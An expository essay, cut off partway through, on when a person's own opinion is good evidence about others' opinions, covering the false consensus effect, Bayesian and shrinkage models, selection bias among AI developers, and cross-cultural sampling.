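# Projecting from oneself when one is not typical of the population

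## Why one's own response is evidence about other people

Projection means estimating what other people think, want or do from what one thinks, wants or does oneself. It is among the most common forms of social judgement, because people constantly have to guess the preferences of others they have not asked. A host plans a menu this way, and a civil servant drafting a form may test the wording only on herself. Developers of AI systems project when they decide what a good answer looks like, and so do annotators, whom AI companies pay to rate or label the text and model outputs used to train or test those systems.

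A person who projects treats their own response as a sample of one, or self-sample, from a target population, meaning the people whose values or opinions they want to estimate. They can learn a fair amount this way if they are in effect a random member of that population, but usually less if their training, income or job sets them apart. For a long time, though, many psychologists regarded projection as a mistake no matter who did it.

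### The false consensus effect

The best-known evidence comes from the last of four studies in Ross, Greene and House's *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), conducted at Stanford. The experimenter asked 80 undergraduates who had volunteered for research on communication to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and tallying what passers-by said to them. The board read “Eat at Joe's” for half of the students and “Repent” for the other half. Anyone who declined would still get course credit. All the students chose in private and then estimated what percentage of students would agree to wear the board.

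Of the 80, 48 agreed, and on average they estimated that 62.2% would agree. The 32 who refused estimated 33.0%. The gap between the two groups' estimates was wider for the “Repent” board. Of the 40 students who saw it, the 20 who agreed to wear it estimated agreement at 63.5%, and the 20 who refused estimated it at 23.3%.

Questionnaires produced the same pattern. Ross and colleagues gave each of 320 students one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two options, such as paying a speeding fine by post or contesting it in court. Averaged over the stories, students who preferred the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while students who preferred the second estimated 48.5%. Another 80 students classified themselves on 34 personal traits, habits and expectations. On 32 of these, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common,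 on average, than the other students did. The difference was often small, and for everyday activities such as playing tennis it was never statistically significant.

People who hold a view or make a choice estimate it to be more common than other people estimate it to be. This is called the false consensus effect. The definition compares the two groups' estimates, so it does not require anyone to think they are in the majority. In an example from the same paper, a man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him. He still shows the effect if he thinks his choice is slightly less unusual than other people think it is.

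Ross and colleagues interpreted their results as an egocentric bias and offered several explanations. People may want to see their own choices as normal. They spend time with others who resemble them, so the behaviour they observe is a skewed sample. Their own choice also comes to mind more easily than the alternative. Finally, they fill in the missing details of an ambiguous situation in one particular way, which affects both their choice and their estimate. For example, a student who imagines jeering passers-by will refuse the sandwich board and expect others to refuse too. Other psychologists took up the finding quickly. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, cite a 1985 review that had already counted 115 studies showing it.

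Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, reconstruct the reasoning for calling the consensus false. Those who agreed and those who refused are estimating the same quantity, so if their average estimates differ, at least one must be wrong. The averages would have been the same if everyone had ignored their own response. On this view, one's own response is a single case and deserves almost no weight once any other information is available.

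### Dawes's reply

The psychologist Robyn Dawes criticized this reasoning in two papers, published in 1989 and 1990. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999), he restated his argument using the example of a bag of blue and red chips in unknown proportions. One person draws a blue chip, another draws a red one, and each estimates the share of blue chips in the bag. Their estimates should differ because they have different evidence, so at least one will be inaccurate even though neither person has reasoned badly.

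The estimates should differ, because even a single chip carries some information. A sample of 100,000 chips is just 100,000 single draws, so if no draw ever moved the estimate, the whole sample could not move it either. Anyone willing to learn from an opinion poll therefore has to accept that a sample of one is also informative.

How much information it carries depends on what one believed beforehand. The simplest case is complete ignorance. Let θ be the share of the population who would say yes to some question, and let every value of θ between 0 and 1 be equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). The expected share is then 1/2. Now one consults oneself and finds that one's own answer is yes. That observation had probability θ, so Bayes's rule, which reweights each hypothesis by how probable it made the evidence, multiplies the flat prior by θ. After rescaling so that the total probability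 is 1, the new density is 2θ, and the new expected share is

∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

For somebody whose own answer is no, the density becomes 2(1 − θ), and the expected share of people who would say yes is

∫₀¹ θ · 2(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3.

Two perfectly rational people who start from the same ignorance but respond differently should therefore give estimates 33 percentage points apart once each takes their own response into account. Krueger and Clement reach the same result with an urn of 100 chips, which could hold any of 101 mixtures of blue and red. Drawing one blue chip raises the probability of the mixture with 80 blue chips from 0.0099 to 0.0158 and rules out the all-red mixture. With the mixtures weighted by their revised probabilities, the chance that a further draw is blue is 0.67.

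The calculation extends to larger samples. If k people out of n have said yes, the expected share is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which statisticians call the rule of succession. Suppose two people see the responses of the same n randomly chosen others, k of whom said yes, and each then adds their own response. The one who says yes has k + 1 yeses among n + 1 responses and should estimate (k + 2)/(n + 3), while the one who says no should estimate (k + 1)/(n + 3). Their estimates differ by 1/(n + 3), whatever the others said. The table shows how fast this difference shrinks as n grows when all the others have said yes.

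| Others observed, all saying yes | Estimate if one's own answer is yes | Estimate if one's own answer is no | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 83% | 67% | 17 |
| 20 | 96% | 91% | 4 |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 1 |

In this calculation, one's own response counts exactly as much as the response of any one other person. That is a lot when nothing else is known, but very little once even a small survey is available. Engelmann and Strobel therefore use a stricter definition, under which the consensus effect is false only if people give their own choice more weight than that of a randomly chosen other person from the same population. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do this.

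By this standard, the Stanford students' estimates look much more reasonable. The estimates of those who agreed to wear a sandwich board and those who refused differed by 29 points on average, slightly less than the 33 points that a uniform prior would justify. But this doesn't show that the estimates were justified, because a uniform prior is a strong assumption. Stanford students presumably knew something about how other Stanford students behave, which would justify a smaller gap.

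The dependence on the prior has a simple form. Write m for the share one expected beforehand and V for the variance of one's prior beliefs about it. A yes from oneself raises the expected share to m + V/m, and a no lowers it to m − V/(1 − m). The difference between the two is

V / [m(1 − m)].

This ratio is also the self-weight, the share of the final estimate that comes from one's own response. The rest comes from the prior expectation m. For a uniform prior, V is 1/12 and m is 1/2, which gives the 1/3 above. If one is sure that the population share lies between 25% and 75% but has no idea where in that range, the self-weight falls to about 0.08. With a range of 45% to 55% it is about 0.003, and introspection is practically worthless. One's own response is most informative when the population might, as far as one knows, lean heavily either way.

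Defenders of the word "false" also argued that people's errors tend to lean towards their own response. Those who say yes tend to overestimate the number of yeses, and those who say no tend to underestimate it. Dawes answered that this is ordinary sampling error, which occurs with any honest sample. If a researcher estimates the average weight at a college by weighing five students picked at random, the estimate will tend to be too high when the five are heavy and too low when they are light, although the method is unbiased.

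Dawes also gave a small example with three people and two yes-or-no items. One person endorses the first item and two endorse the second. Somebody who knows that the endorsement rates are 1/3 and 2/3, but not which rate belongs to which item, could guess 1/2 for both, with a mean squared error of 1/36, or about 0.028. He proposed instead guessing 5/9 for an item one endorses and 4/9 for an item one does not, which lowers the mean squared error to 2/81, or about 0.025.

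The gain is small, and only two of the three people benefit. Those two are in the majority on both items, and their squared error falls to 1/81. The third is in the minority on both, and their squared error rises to 4/81, higher than if they had played safe. Dawes's rule is best for someone who cannot tell which of the three they are.

The calculation in this example uses only the two endorsement rates, so it would give the same result with three million people as with three. One's own response is evidence about the others even though it does not influence them, just as a blue chip is evidence about the bag it was drawn from. Colleagues to whom Dawes showed the example accepted it for a different reason. They said that in a group of three, one's own answer makes up a third of the total and so helps to cause the result, and that the inference would vanish in a large group.

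### A model with two states

The economist Christoph Vanberg makes a similar argument about economic experiments in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*. In many of these experiments, people's behaviour correlates with what they believe others expect of them. Some economists have concluded that the beliefs drive the behaviour, for instance because people feel guilty about disappointing others. Vanberg shows that the correlation would appear among rational people even if their beliefs had no effect on their behaviour.

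In a simple model, the world is in one of two equally likely states, High or Low, and nobody can observe which. Each person receives a private signal that matches the true state with probability p > 1/2, and acts on it. The signal can represent a taste, or an opinion about what is fair or proper in the situation.

Take someone whose signal is High. By Bayes's rule they should believe with probability p that the state is High. Another person can share their signal in two ways. Either the state is High and the other person's signal is right, which has probability p × p, or the state is Low and the other person's signal is wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of a match is therefore

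p² + (1 − p)².

When p is 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. It is always above one half, so everybody in the model should expect the next person to act as they do. The variance formula gives the same number, since the share of people with a High signal is either 0.8 or 0.2 and the self-weight is 0.36. Beliefs about others' beliefs lean the same way. With p at 0.8, each person should think that others, on average, put a probability of about 0.56 on the action that person takes.

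Suppose the state is High. Then 80% of people have a High signal and expect the next person to match them with probability 0.68, which is too low, since the true probability is 0.8. The other 20% have a Low signal and expect a match with the same probability, but their true probability is only 0.2. On average across the population, the expectation is correct, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The minority's expectation is still far too high, and they cannot find this out because their own signal is the only evidence they have.

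Vanberg grants that in situations people meet again and again, those with minority tastes will discover that their tastes are unusual and stop projecting. In a novel situation, he argues, even someone in the minority would naturally start by assuming that their own reaction is the most common one. That seems right for someone with no track record of being unusual, but less convincing for someone who has been in the minority on many related questions, because that history is also evidence about the new one.

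### How projection can improve accuracy

These arguments make projection reasonable in principle, but whether it makes people's predictions more accurate is a separate question. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average peer at graduate school, or their own spouse. Participants projected a good deal, yet 65% of them would have predicted more accurately had they given their own positions more weight, apparently because they had trouble identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently.

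The benefit depended heavily on whom they were predicting. Only 16% of people projected too much when predicting their peers, compared with 24% when predicting their spouses and 63% when predicting the average consumer. Dawes explains that the business students' own answers happened to be negatively related to the consumers' answers, so the students were extrapolating from a misleading sample.

Most people's responses correlate positively with those of the population, and an example with four film actors in Krueger and Clement shows why. Suppose that 70% of filmgoers like Actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D, and that a person's opinion of one actor is unrelated to their opinion of the others. There are 16 possible patterns of likes and dislikes. For each pattern, one can compute the correlation, across the four actors, between the person's own answers and the share of the population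 who like each actor.

The most common pattern, with probability 0.7⁴ or 24%, is to agree with the majority on all four actors, liking A and B and disliking C and D. These people's tastes correlate perfectly with the population's. Another 41% disagree with the majority on exactly one actor and have a correlation of 0.58, so 65% of filmgoers have a positive correlation. Another 18% have a correlation of zero, and 9% like or dislike all four actors, which leaves the correlation undefined. Only 8% have a negative correlation.

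A filmgoer who knows only their own tastes is right to guess that the actors they like are popular. They will probably be wrong about some actors, but they cannot know which ones, so their best policy is to guess every time that they are in the majority.

The advantage can be modest on real questions. Krueger and Clement had 122 students at Brown University say whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory and then estimate how many adults in general would agree. The students' own answers correlated with the actual national percentages at 0.18 on average, but their estimates correlated at only 0.07. When the researchers controlled statistically for the students' own answers, the correlation for the estimates fell to 0.01, so what little accuracy the estimates had came from projecting. Dawes reports a similar finding from a study he did with Matthew Mulford, in which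 students in Oregon guessed how the majority at Berkeley had answered personality questions. Guesses that matched the guesser's own answer tended to be quite accurate, while the others had no accuracy.

None of this settles how far to project. A filmgoer who likes actors A, B and C and dislikes D might estimate that 80% of people like each of the first three and 20% like D, or might say 60% and 40%. Both sets of estimates rank the actors in the same way and correlate equally well with the true percentages. But the errors in the 80/20 estimates lean towards the filmgoer's own preferences, while those in the 60/40 estimates lean slightly the other way. Krueger and Clement use the name “truly false consensus effect” only for a lean towards one's own preferences, which they treat as the irrational part of projection.

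### The assumption of a common distribution

All of these results assume that one's own response and other people's responses come from the same unknown distribution. The chips come from one bag, and everybody's signal in Vanberg's model has the same probability of being right. In the actor example, the 65% is a share of filmgoers, and it is a particular person's probability of having representative tastes only if nothing distinguishes that person from the others.

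Statisticians express the assumption as exchangeability. One's own response is exchangeable with other people's in the population if swapping it with any of theirs would not change the probabilities. Before anyone has answered, “I say yes and she says no” must be as likely as “I say no and she says yes”. For a large population, a theorem of the probabilist Bruno de Finetti makes this equivalent to treating all the responses as independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

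Exchangeability does not require that the person was selected at random. Dawes grants the objection that a subject is not a random draw for himself or herself, but asks why the subject should be any more or less diagnostic of what Stanford students would do than the previous subject was. Vanberg supports the assumption by arguing that people share both tastes and ideas of proper conduct with their species and culture, so that a person's own first taste of an unfamiliar food gives some evidence of how others will like it.

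The inference therefore depends on what people know about themselves in relation to the target population. A Stanford student with no reason to think she is less typical than her classmates can treat her own answer as one more random draw from the student population. If she knows that people in her position tend to answer differently from the population she is trying to estimate, she can no longer treat her response as interchangeable with anyone else's, and the figures of 2/3 and 1/3 do not apply to her.

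## How membership of an unusual group weakens the evidence

A developer at an AI company wants to estimate the public's average comfort with AI systems answering medical questions. The scale runs from 0 (not at all comfortable) to 100 (completely comfortable), and her own answer is 80. She has no survey, and she suspects that developers see this question differently from other people, so she cannot treat her 80 as a random draw from the public. Her answer is still some evidence. She goes to the same doctors as everyone else and reads much of the same news, and whatever makes the public comfortable or uneasy has probably affected her too.

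A developer can be exchangeable with other developers without being exchangeable with the public. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as going from a population or sample to a new individual, justified by either exchangeability or the statistician R. A. Fisher's concept of a subpopulation. The developer has to infer in the opposite direction, from herself to the subpopulation of developers and then to the public. How much evidence she loses depends on what she knows about how developers differ from everyone else.

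### The deviation model

Her answer x has three parts:

x = μ + g + e.

Here μ is the population mean, which she wants to know. The group deviation g is the average developer's answer minus μ, and the individual deviation e is her own answer minus the average developer's. She observes only her own answer, which is the sum μ + g + e.

Before considering her own case, she expects the population mean to be m, and her uncertainty about it has variance V. She expects the group deviation to be b, and her uncertainty about that has variance D. Individual deviations average zero across developers by definition and have variance S. We assume for now that the three parts are independent, so learning the population mean would not change her beliefs about the group deviation.

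She should have expected her own answer to be m + b. The surprise in her actual answer is therefore

x − b − m = (μ − m) + (g − b) + e.

Only the first term on the right concerns the public. The second is a mistake about her group, and the third is her own peculiarity. She cannot separate them, so the best she can do is to credit some fraction w of the surprise to the public and estimate μ as m + w(x − b − m). Her error is then (1 − w)(μ − m) − w[(g − b) + e], and its expected square is

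(1 − w)²V + w²(D + S).

The first term is the cost of ignoring what her answer reveals about the public, and it shrinks as w rises. The second is the cost of mistaking her own or her group's oddity for public opinion, and it grows with w. The sum is smallest where (1 − w)V = w(D + S), which gives

w = V / (V + D + S),

and so the best estimate of the population mean is

m + [V / (V + D + S)] (x − b − m).

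The fraction w is the self-weight. If all three parts follow normal distributions, no other rule has a smaller expected squared error. If they don't, this is still the best rule that is linear in x.

The result is an example of shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate toward a more reliable one by an amount that depends on their relative uncertainty. Vasishth (2018), in *Hierarchical Linear Models*, gives the general rule that the best estimate averages the prior expectation and the data, each weighted by its precision (1 divided by the variance). The developer's prior has precision 1/V and her corrected answer has precision 1/(D + S), and weighting them by these precisions gives the same formula.

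For a random member of the population, there is no separate group term, so the self-weight is V/(V + S). This is also the correlation between the answers of two randomly chosen members, who share only the population mean. Dawes (1999) observes that correlation is symmetric, so anyone who would use a population's average to predict an individual must accept the individual as evidence about the average. The 2/3 result for yes-or-no questions is a special case in which V is 1/12 and S averages 1/6, so the self-weight is 1/3.

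### Known and unknown deviations

Suppose the developer's prior expectation is m = 50 with V = 400, a standard deviation of 20 points. Individual answers vary more, with S = 900, a standard deviation of 30 points, and the public's answers vary around their own average by the same amount. Let D = 225, so that her uncertainty about how far developers differ from the public has a standard deviation of 15 points.

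If she were a random member of the public, her self-weight would be 400/1,300, or 0.31. Because she is a developer, it is 400/1,525, or 0.26. The table shows what she should conclude from her own answer of 80 under four assumptions about developers.

| What she believes about developers | b | D | Self-weight | Estimate of the public's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not differ from the public | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 59.2 |
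| They may differ, in either direction | 0 | 225 | 0.26 | 57.9 |
| They are exactly 15 points more comfortable | 15 | 0 | 0.31 | 54.6 |
| They are about 15 points more comfortable | 15 | 225 | 0.26 | 53.9 |

A known deviation does not change the self-weight. She subtracts 15 from her answer and treats the resulting 65 as she would a 65 from a random member of the public. If the deviation is unknown, she has no figure to subtract and can only trust her answer less. In this example, the subtraction lowers the estimate by 4.6 points and the uncertainty lowers it by 1.4.

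Subtracting the deviation can even reverse the direction in which she should revise her estimate. If she had answered 50, the average she expected for the public, she would have been 15 points less comfortable than she expected the average developer to be. Under the last row's assumptions, she should then lower her estimate of the public's average to about 46. An answer of 65 would leave the estimate at 50, because she would have predicted that answer for a developer.

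Some evidence suggests that people can make this kind of correction when they are told the bias. Calford and Chakraborty (2022), in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, gave experimental subjects signals whose bias was transparent, and 63% made unbiased reports. The rest were split between correcting too little and too much. A developer has a harder task because nobody tells her the value of b. If she sets it to 0 when the truth is 15, her estimate will be about 4 points too high on average, and taking more care over the rest of the calculation won't reduce that error.

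Outside the laboratory, people seem to make a cruder adjustment based on whether they belong to the group they are judging. Robbins and Krueger (2005) found in a meta-analysis, *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, that people project more strongly onto their own groups than onto others. Krueger and Clement describe an earlier experiment in which people projected too much onto the general population and onto their own sex, but not onto the other sex. A developer belongs to the general population, so she may feel no need to adjust when judging it, even though she is not at all typical of it.

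### Why the loss is small for one person

The weight on her own answer falls only from 0.31 to 0.26, even though her group might be 15 or 20 points away from everyone else, because one person's answer was already imprecise. Individual differences contributed a variance of 900, and uncertainty about developers raises the total to 1,125. Before she consulted herself, her belief about the public had a standard deviation of 20 points. Her answer reduces it to 17.2, compared with 16.6 if she were a random member of the public.

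Her self-weight would halve only if D reached 1,300, a standard deviation of 36 points. She would then be less sure of where developers as a whole stand relative to the public than of where one developer stands relative to other developers. That is possible on some questions, but unusual.

The loss is much larger when members of the group agree with one another. If S were only 25, a random member of an equally uniform public would have a self-weight of 0.94, and the same D of 225 would lower it to 0.62. Averaging many developers' answers has a similar effect because it reduces the individual noise but not the group deviation. Unusual membership therefore weakens the evidence from a pool of people more than the evidence from one person.

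### What a group label adds

Everyone belongs to some group that might differ from the public, such as nurses, farmers or people who live near airports. If belonging to such a group were enough to reduce the weight a person should give their own case, nobody could count as a random member of the public.

The answer of a random member of the public already includes their group's deviation from the public average. Suppose the public's total variance of 900 consists of 100 from differences between occupational averages and 800 from differences within occupations. If a person learns that she is a nurse, but has no idea how nurses answer and no reason to think they are more unusual than other occupations, then D = 100 and S = 800. These still add up to 900, the variance she had already allowed for, so her self-weight is still 0.31.

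For a member of an occupation with D = 225 and the same S, the self-weight is 0.28. For someone whose occupation reliably stays close to the public, with D = 25, it is 0.33, slightly higher than for a random member of the public. Knowing a person's group therefore lowers the self-weight only if that group's deviation is more uncertain than that of a randomly chosen person's group. The self-weight would be highest for someone who knew her group's deviation exactly, because she could subtract it, leaving only the individual noise of 800.

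The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes a related dispute among statisticians. In 1972, Oscar Kempthorne objected to the exchangeable priors that Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith proposed for problems such as comparing schools. He asked whether such a prior was realistic when records showed that "schools differ widely" and that students from different backgrounds performed differently on tests.

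In the terms used here, his remark covers two kinds of knowledge. Knowing that schools differ widely, without knowing which ones score high, is a reason to assume a large variance between schools, but they can still be treated as exchangeable. By contrast, knowing that a particular school serves a poor district and tends to score low gives that school its own expected deviation. The same post explains that, in the simplest hierarchical model, how far to pull each estimate toward the overall average depends on how much the underlying effects vary relative to the uncertainty in estimating them.

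Krueger and Clement make a similar point from psychology. They argue that without individuating knowledge, any one subject is as representative as the next. People have a lot of such knowledge about themselves, and Krueger and Clement suspect that it leads them to conclude, wrongly, that their own responses are especially informative about the population. In the deviation model, such knowledge can raise or lower self-weight. A developer's job is clearly relevant to medical AI, but most of what she knows about herself, such as her shoe size or her fondness for jazz, is irrelevant and should not change her self-weight.

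### Groups that do not move with the public

So far we have assumed that the group deviation is independent of the population mean. This means that if the public turned out to be 10 points more comfortable than expected, developers would on average be 10 points more comfortable too. But developers might form their opinions about medical AI mainly from technical results, in which case their opinions would be much the same whatever the public thinks.

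Let k be the number of points by which the group's average moves for each point of difference in the population's average. The best estimate becomes

m + [kV / (k²V + D + S)] (x − b − m),

where D now covers only the part of the group's position that the public's position doesn't predict. With k = 1 this is the earlier formula. In the running example the self-weight is 0.26 when k is 1, about 0.16 when k is 0.5, and zero when k is 0. If the group moves against the public, with k at −0.25, the self-weight is about −0.09. A high answer from a member of such a group is then a slight reason to lower the estimate for everyone else.

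The same change can be made to Vanberg's two-state model, in which private signals match the true state with probability p. In a 2019 version of his paper, he assumes a shared distribution only within a reference group, typically students at the same university. Someone estimating a wider population needs to know how their own signal relates to the signals in that population.

Suppose that someone's signal follows the common distribution only half the time and is otherwise a coin toss. With p at 0.8, their signal is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The chance that it matches the signal of an ordinary member of the population is

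0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59,

compared with 0.68 for two ordinary members. The advantage over a coin toss has halved, from 18 percentage points to 9, and the self-weight has halved with it, from 0.36 to 0.18. This is a heavier loss than in the running example, because half the time the person's signal has no connection with anyone else's.

### Selection on the trait itself

An AI developer's own liking for AI can be weak evidence that people in general like it. People who like AI are more likely to become AI developers, and those who dislike it are more likely to leave the field, so the group has been filtered by the same attitude the developer wants to estimate.

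In an example with invented figures, a developer starts by giving a 50% chance that most of the public likes AI. If most of the public does, 95% of developers like it too. If most of the public does not, 90% of developers still do. With 1,000 developers in each case, 1,850 like AI, and 950 of those are in the case where most of the public does too. A developer who likes AI should therefore put the probability that most of the public likes it at 950/1,850, or about 51%, so she learns almost nothing about the public from her own opinion.

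Of the 150 developers who dislike AI, 100 live in the world where the public dislikes it, so a developer who finds that she dislikes AI should put the probability that the public dislikes it at 67%.

A developer who dislikes AI is stronger evidence about the public's view than one who likes it, because Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of an answer's frequencies in the two worlds. In the world where the public dislikes AI, 90% of developers like it and 10% dislike it. In the other world, the figures are 95% and 5%. Liking AI therefore changes the odds by a factor of only 1.06, while disliking it changes them by a factor of 2. Each answer's frequency differs by 5 percentage points between the worlds, but 5 points is a much larger proportion of 5% than of 90%.

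On average, developers learn less about public opinion from their own answers than ordinary members of the public do. If 70% of the public likes AI in one world and 30% in the other, an ordinary member should be 70% confident that the majority shares their answer, whatever it is. Averaged over the two worlds, 92.5% of developers like AI and should be only 51% confident that the majority agrees with them. The other 7.5% dislike it and should be 67% confident that the majority agrees with them, which is still slightly less than an ordinary member's 70%. Before anyone answers, the variance of the belief about which world is real is 0.25. An ordinary member's answer removes 16% of that variance on average, and a developer's removes less than 1%.

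Political scientists have a parallel result about advisers. Myers (1998), building on earlier work by Randall Calvert, argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that biased sources can be useful to leaders because an unexpected recommendation from one is a warning that a neutral adviser could not give. For example, if a minister who has favoured every previous intervention opposes a new one, something is probably wrong with it.

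In the experiment in *Audi Alteram Partem*, information sources report the true state of the world when they are informed and name their favourite state when they are not. Only an informed source would name the other state, so that report is conclusive. A report of the favourite state is weaker evidence because it could come from knowledge or bias.

The same arithmetic applies to a person consulting her own opinion, even though she is not a strategic adviser. Suppose that, in Vanberg's model, a developer's signal follows the common distribution half the time and is automatically "like" otherwise. If her signal is "like", it has only a 0.56 chance of matching that of an ordinary member of the public, because it may be automatic. If it is "dislike", it must have come from the common distribution, so the chance of a match is the full 0.68.

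That reasoning depends on why the dissenters dissent. Some developers may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to the public's, such as long hours or a quarrel with management. Suppose these grievances raise the share of developers who dislike AI by 5 percentage points in both cases, to 10% if the public likes AI and 15% if it does not. A developer's dislike then raises the probability that the public does not like AI from 50% to only 60%. Before treating her own dislike as a sign of the public's, a developer should ask whether someone outside the industry could dislike AI for the same reasons.

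### People who know they are often in the minority

All of this assumes that people know which groups set them apart. Some people have more direct evidence that they are unusual, because their tastes and opinions have often turned out to be in the minority. An obvious objection is that these people, at least, should stop projecting.

The strength of that objection depends on how often the person is in the minority. In the film example from the previous section, the average filmgoer is in the minority on 30% of actors. Someone who is in the minority on 40% is more unusual than average but still in the majority on 60%. If they have nothing else to go on, they will do better by guessing that the majority shares their taste than by tossing a coin, though they should be less confident in that guess than other people would be. On yes-or-no questions, a person's own answer is useless as evidence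 only if they are in the minority exactly half the time. If they are in the minority more often than that, their answer is evidence that the majority disagrees with them.

A person's past record of being in the minority also has to be relevant to the new question. In the film example, opinions of different actors are assumed to be unrelated, so someone who was in the minority on Actor A is no more likely than anyone else to be in the minority on Actor D. Real opinions are usually related. Krueger and Clement point out that when answers to different items correlate, a person who sides with the majority once is more likely to do so again. For the same reason, past minority positions are a sign that a person may be in the minority again.

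People who find that they are often in the minority should project less from their own answers, but how much less depends on how many questions they have checked. Suppose a person expects to be in the majority on 70% of questions of a certain kind, and holds that expectation as firmly as if it came from 10 earlier questions. They then compare their answers with the population's on 20 calibration questions, for which the population's answer is already known, and are in the minority on 12. Their probability of being in the majority on the next question is now (7 + 8)/(10 + 20), or exactly one half, so they should stop projecting. If they had checked only three questions and been in the minority on two, the probability would be (7 + 1)/(10 + 3), or about 62%, which is lower than before but still high enough to keep projecting.

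Vanberg replies that the objection does not apply to novel situations. This leads to a testable prediction that the consensus effect should disappear if people play a game repeatedly and learn how others behave.

Krueger and Clement's experiment, which asked students about 40 personality statements, bears on that prediction but does not test it directly. Some students saw the true percentage after each of their estimates, some read a warning about the bias, and some got both. Krueger and Clement found no reliable reduction in projection in any of these conditions, and 71% of the students who got both still leaned too far toward their own answers. Vanberg had in mind people facing the same situation repeatedly, whereas each of these estimates concerned a different statement. The feedback could still have taught the students how typical they were in general, but they do not seem to have used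 it that way.

His reply is weaker if unusual taste carries over from familiar things to new ones. Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) found in *Harbingers of Failure* that it does among shoppers at a large American convenience store chain. Of 8,809 new products, only 40% were still on sale three years later. Using an early batch of products, the researchers scored each customer by the share of their new-product purchases that had failed. They then used the first 15 weeks of sales of a later batch to predict which of those products would survive.

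When all customers were counted alike, products with higher early sales were more likely to survive. However, early purchases predicted failure when they came from customers who had mostly bought products that failed, whom the researchers called harbingers. Purchases by customers who had mostly bought successful products predicted survival. In the fitted model, if half of a product's early sales went to the customers with the worst records, its predicted chance of survival fell from about 40% to under 1% as sales rose from 0 to 100 units. If half went to the customers with the best records, the chance rose to 72%.

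The pattern held when the researchers scored customers on some product categories and made predictions in others, so it didn't only reflect people who like one failed yogurt also liking the next. The signal was stronger for customers who had bought the failed products repeatedly. In the model above, k appears to be negative for these shoppers, even for products they have never seen. Simester, Tucker and Yang (2021), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, extended the finding from single customers to whole postal districts, so groups as well as individuals can deviate in this way.

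The parallel with opinions is not exact. A product can survive with a small but loyal following, without majority approval. The model also measured what a harbinger's purchase adds once everyone else's purchases are known, whereas a person relying on their own reaction doesn't know how others reacted. Still, the findings count against the idea that having been atypical in the past stops mattering when people judge something new.

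The harbingers are also evidence against the advice to ignore one's own response. Anderson and colleagues found that their predictions got worse when they left these customers out, because knowing what the harbingers liked helped to identify products that other people would not like. A person with a long enough record of being in the minority could use their own reactions in the same way, by guessing that if they like something, most people will dislike it.

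To do so, they would need a record of their past choices and how those products fared. The chain of stores knew which products had flopped and who had bought them, but a shopper who enjoyed Diet Crystal Pepsi probably never counted how often products they liked were discontinued. Someone who has never compared their answers with the population's does not know whether they are a harbinger. Most people are not, so it is still reasonable for them to start by projecting, giving their own answer less weight where they know that the groups they belong to are unusual.

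## On which questions being unusual matters

Nobody is unusual in every respect. A linguist has spent years thinking about sentences in a way few people do, but the sentences that sound odd to her may sound just as odd to her neighbours. Linguists as a group could be close to the public on grammar and far from it on politics. In the deviation model, b and D vary by question, so anyone projecting from herself has to ask how much her group is likely to differ from the population on the question at hand.

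People have generalized from members of one national culture, from linguists and from philosophers. Because each of these groups is narrow, other researchers have checked whether these generalizations were safe.

### How much of the variation lies between groups

The standard measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in people's answers that lies between groups. If B is the variance of the group averages, and W is the variance of individuals around their own group's average, the intraclass correlation is

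ρ = B / (B + W).

The intraclass correlation is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when everybody in a group gives the same answer. Someone who knows which group she belongs to, but not how that group answers, should set D equal to B and S equal to W, which makes D/(D + S) equal to the intraclass correlation. For the nurse in the earlier example, it was 100/900, or 11%.

When the intraclass correlation ρ is small, even a very unusual group is likely to be close to the overall average. The standard deviation of the group averages is √ρ times the standard deviation of all individual answers, so a group that is z group standard deviations from the overall average is z√ρ individual standard deviations from it. For a group two standard deviations out among groups, that distance is 0.28 individual standard deviations if ρ is 2%, and 1.1 if ρ is 30%.

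### Western samples and the rest of the world

Psychologists have run most of their experiments on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, often American undergraduates. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reviewed comparisons from across the behavioural sciences and concluded that these subjects are frequently outliers, which makes them a poor basis for claims about human beings in general.

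One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, the largest distortion in any of the societies compared. San foragers in the Kalahari were practically unaffected. A psychologist who tried the illusion on herself and her students would probably have taken it for a fixed feature of human eyesight.

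Another example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Americans typically offer a little under half. In 15 small-scale societies that Henrich and other researchers studied earlier, the average offer ranged from 26% to 58%.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied that such results may reflect different interpretations of the situation rather than deep psychological differences. For instance, when researchers brought a related game about contributing to a common pot to the Orma of Kenya, the players named it after harambee, a local custom of contributing to community projects. This is only partly reassuring for someone who is projecting, because two people who share a sense of fairness but interpret a situation differently will still predict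 each other's behaviour wrongly.

The evidence on personal values looks quite different. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) analysed three datasets, each from a different questionnaire. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries worldwide.

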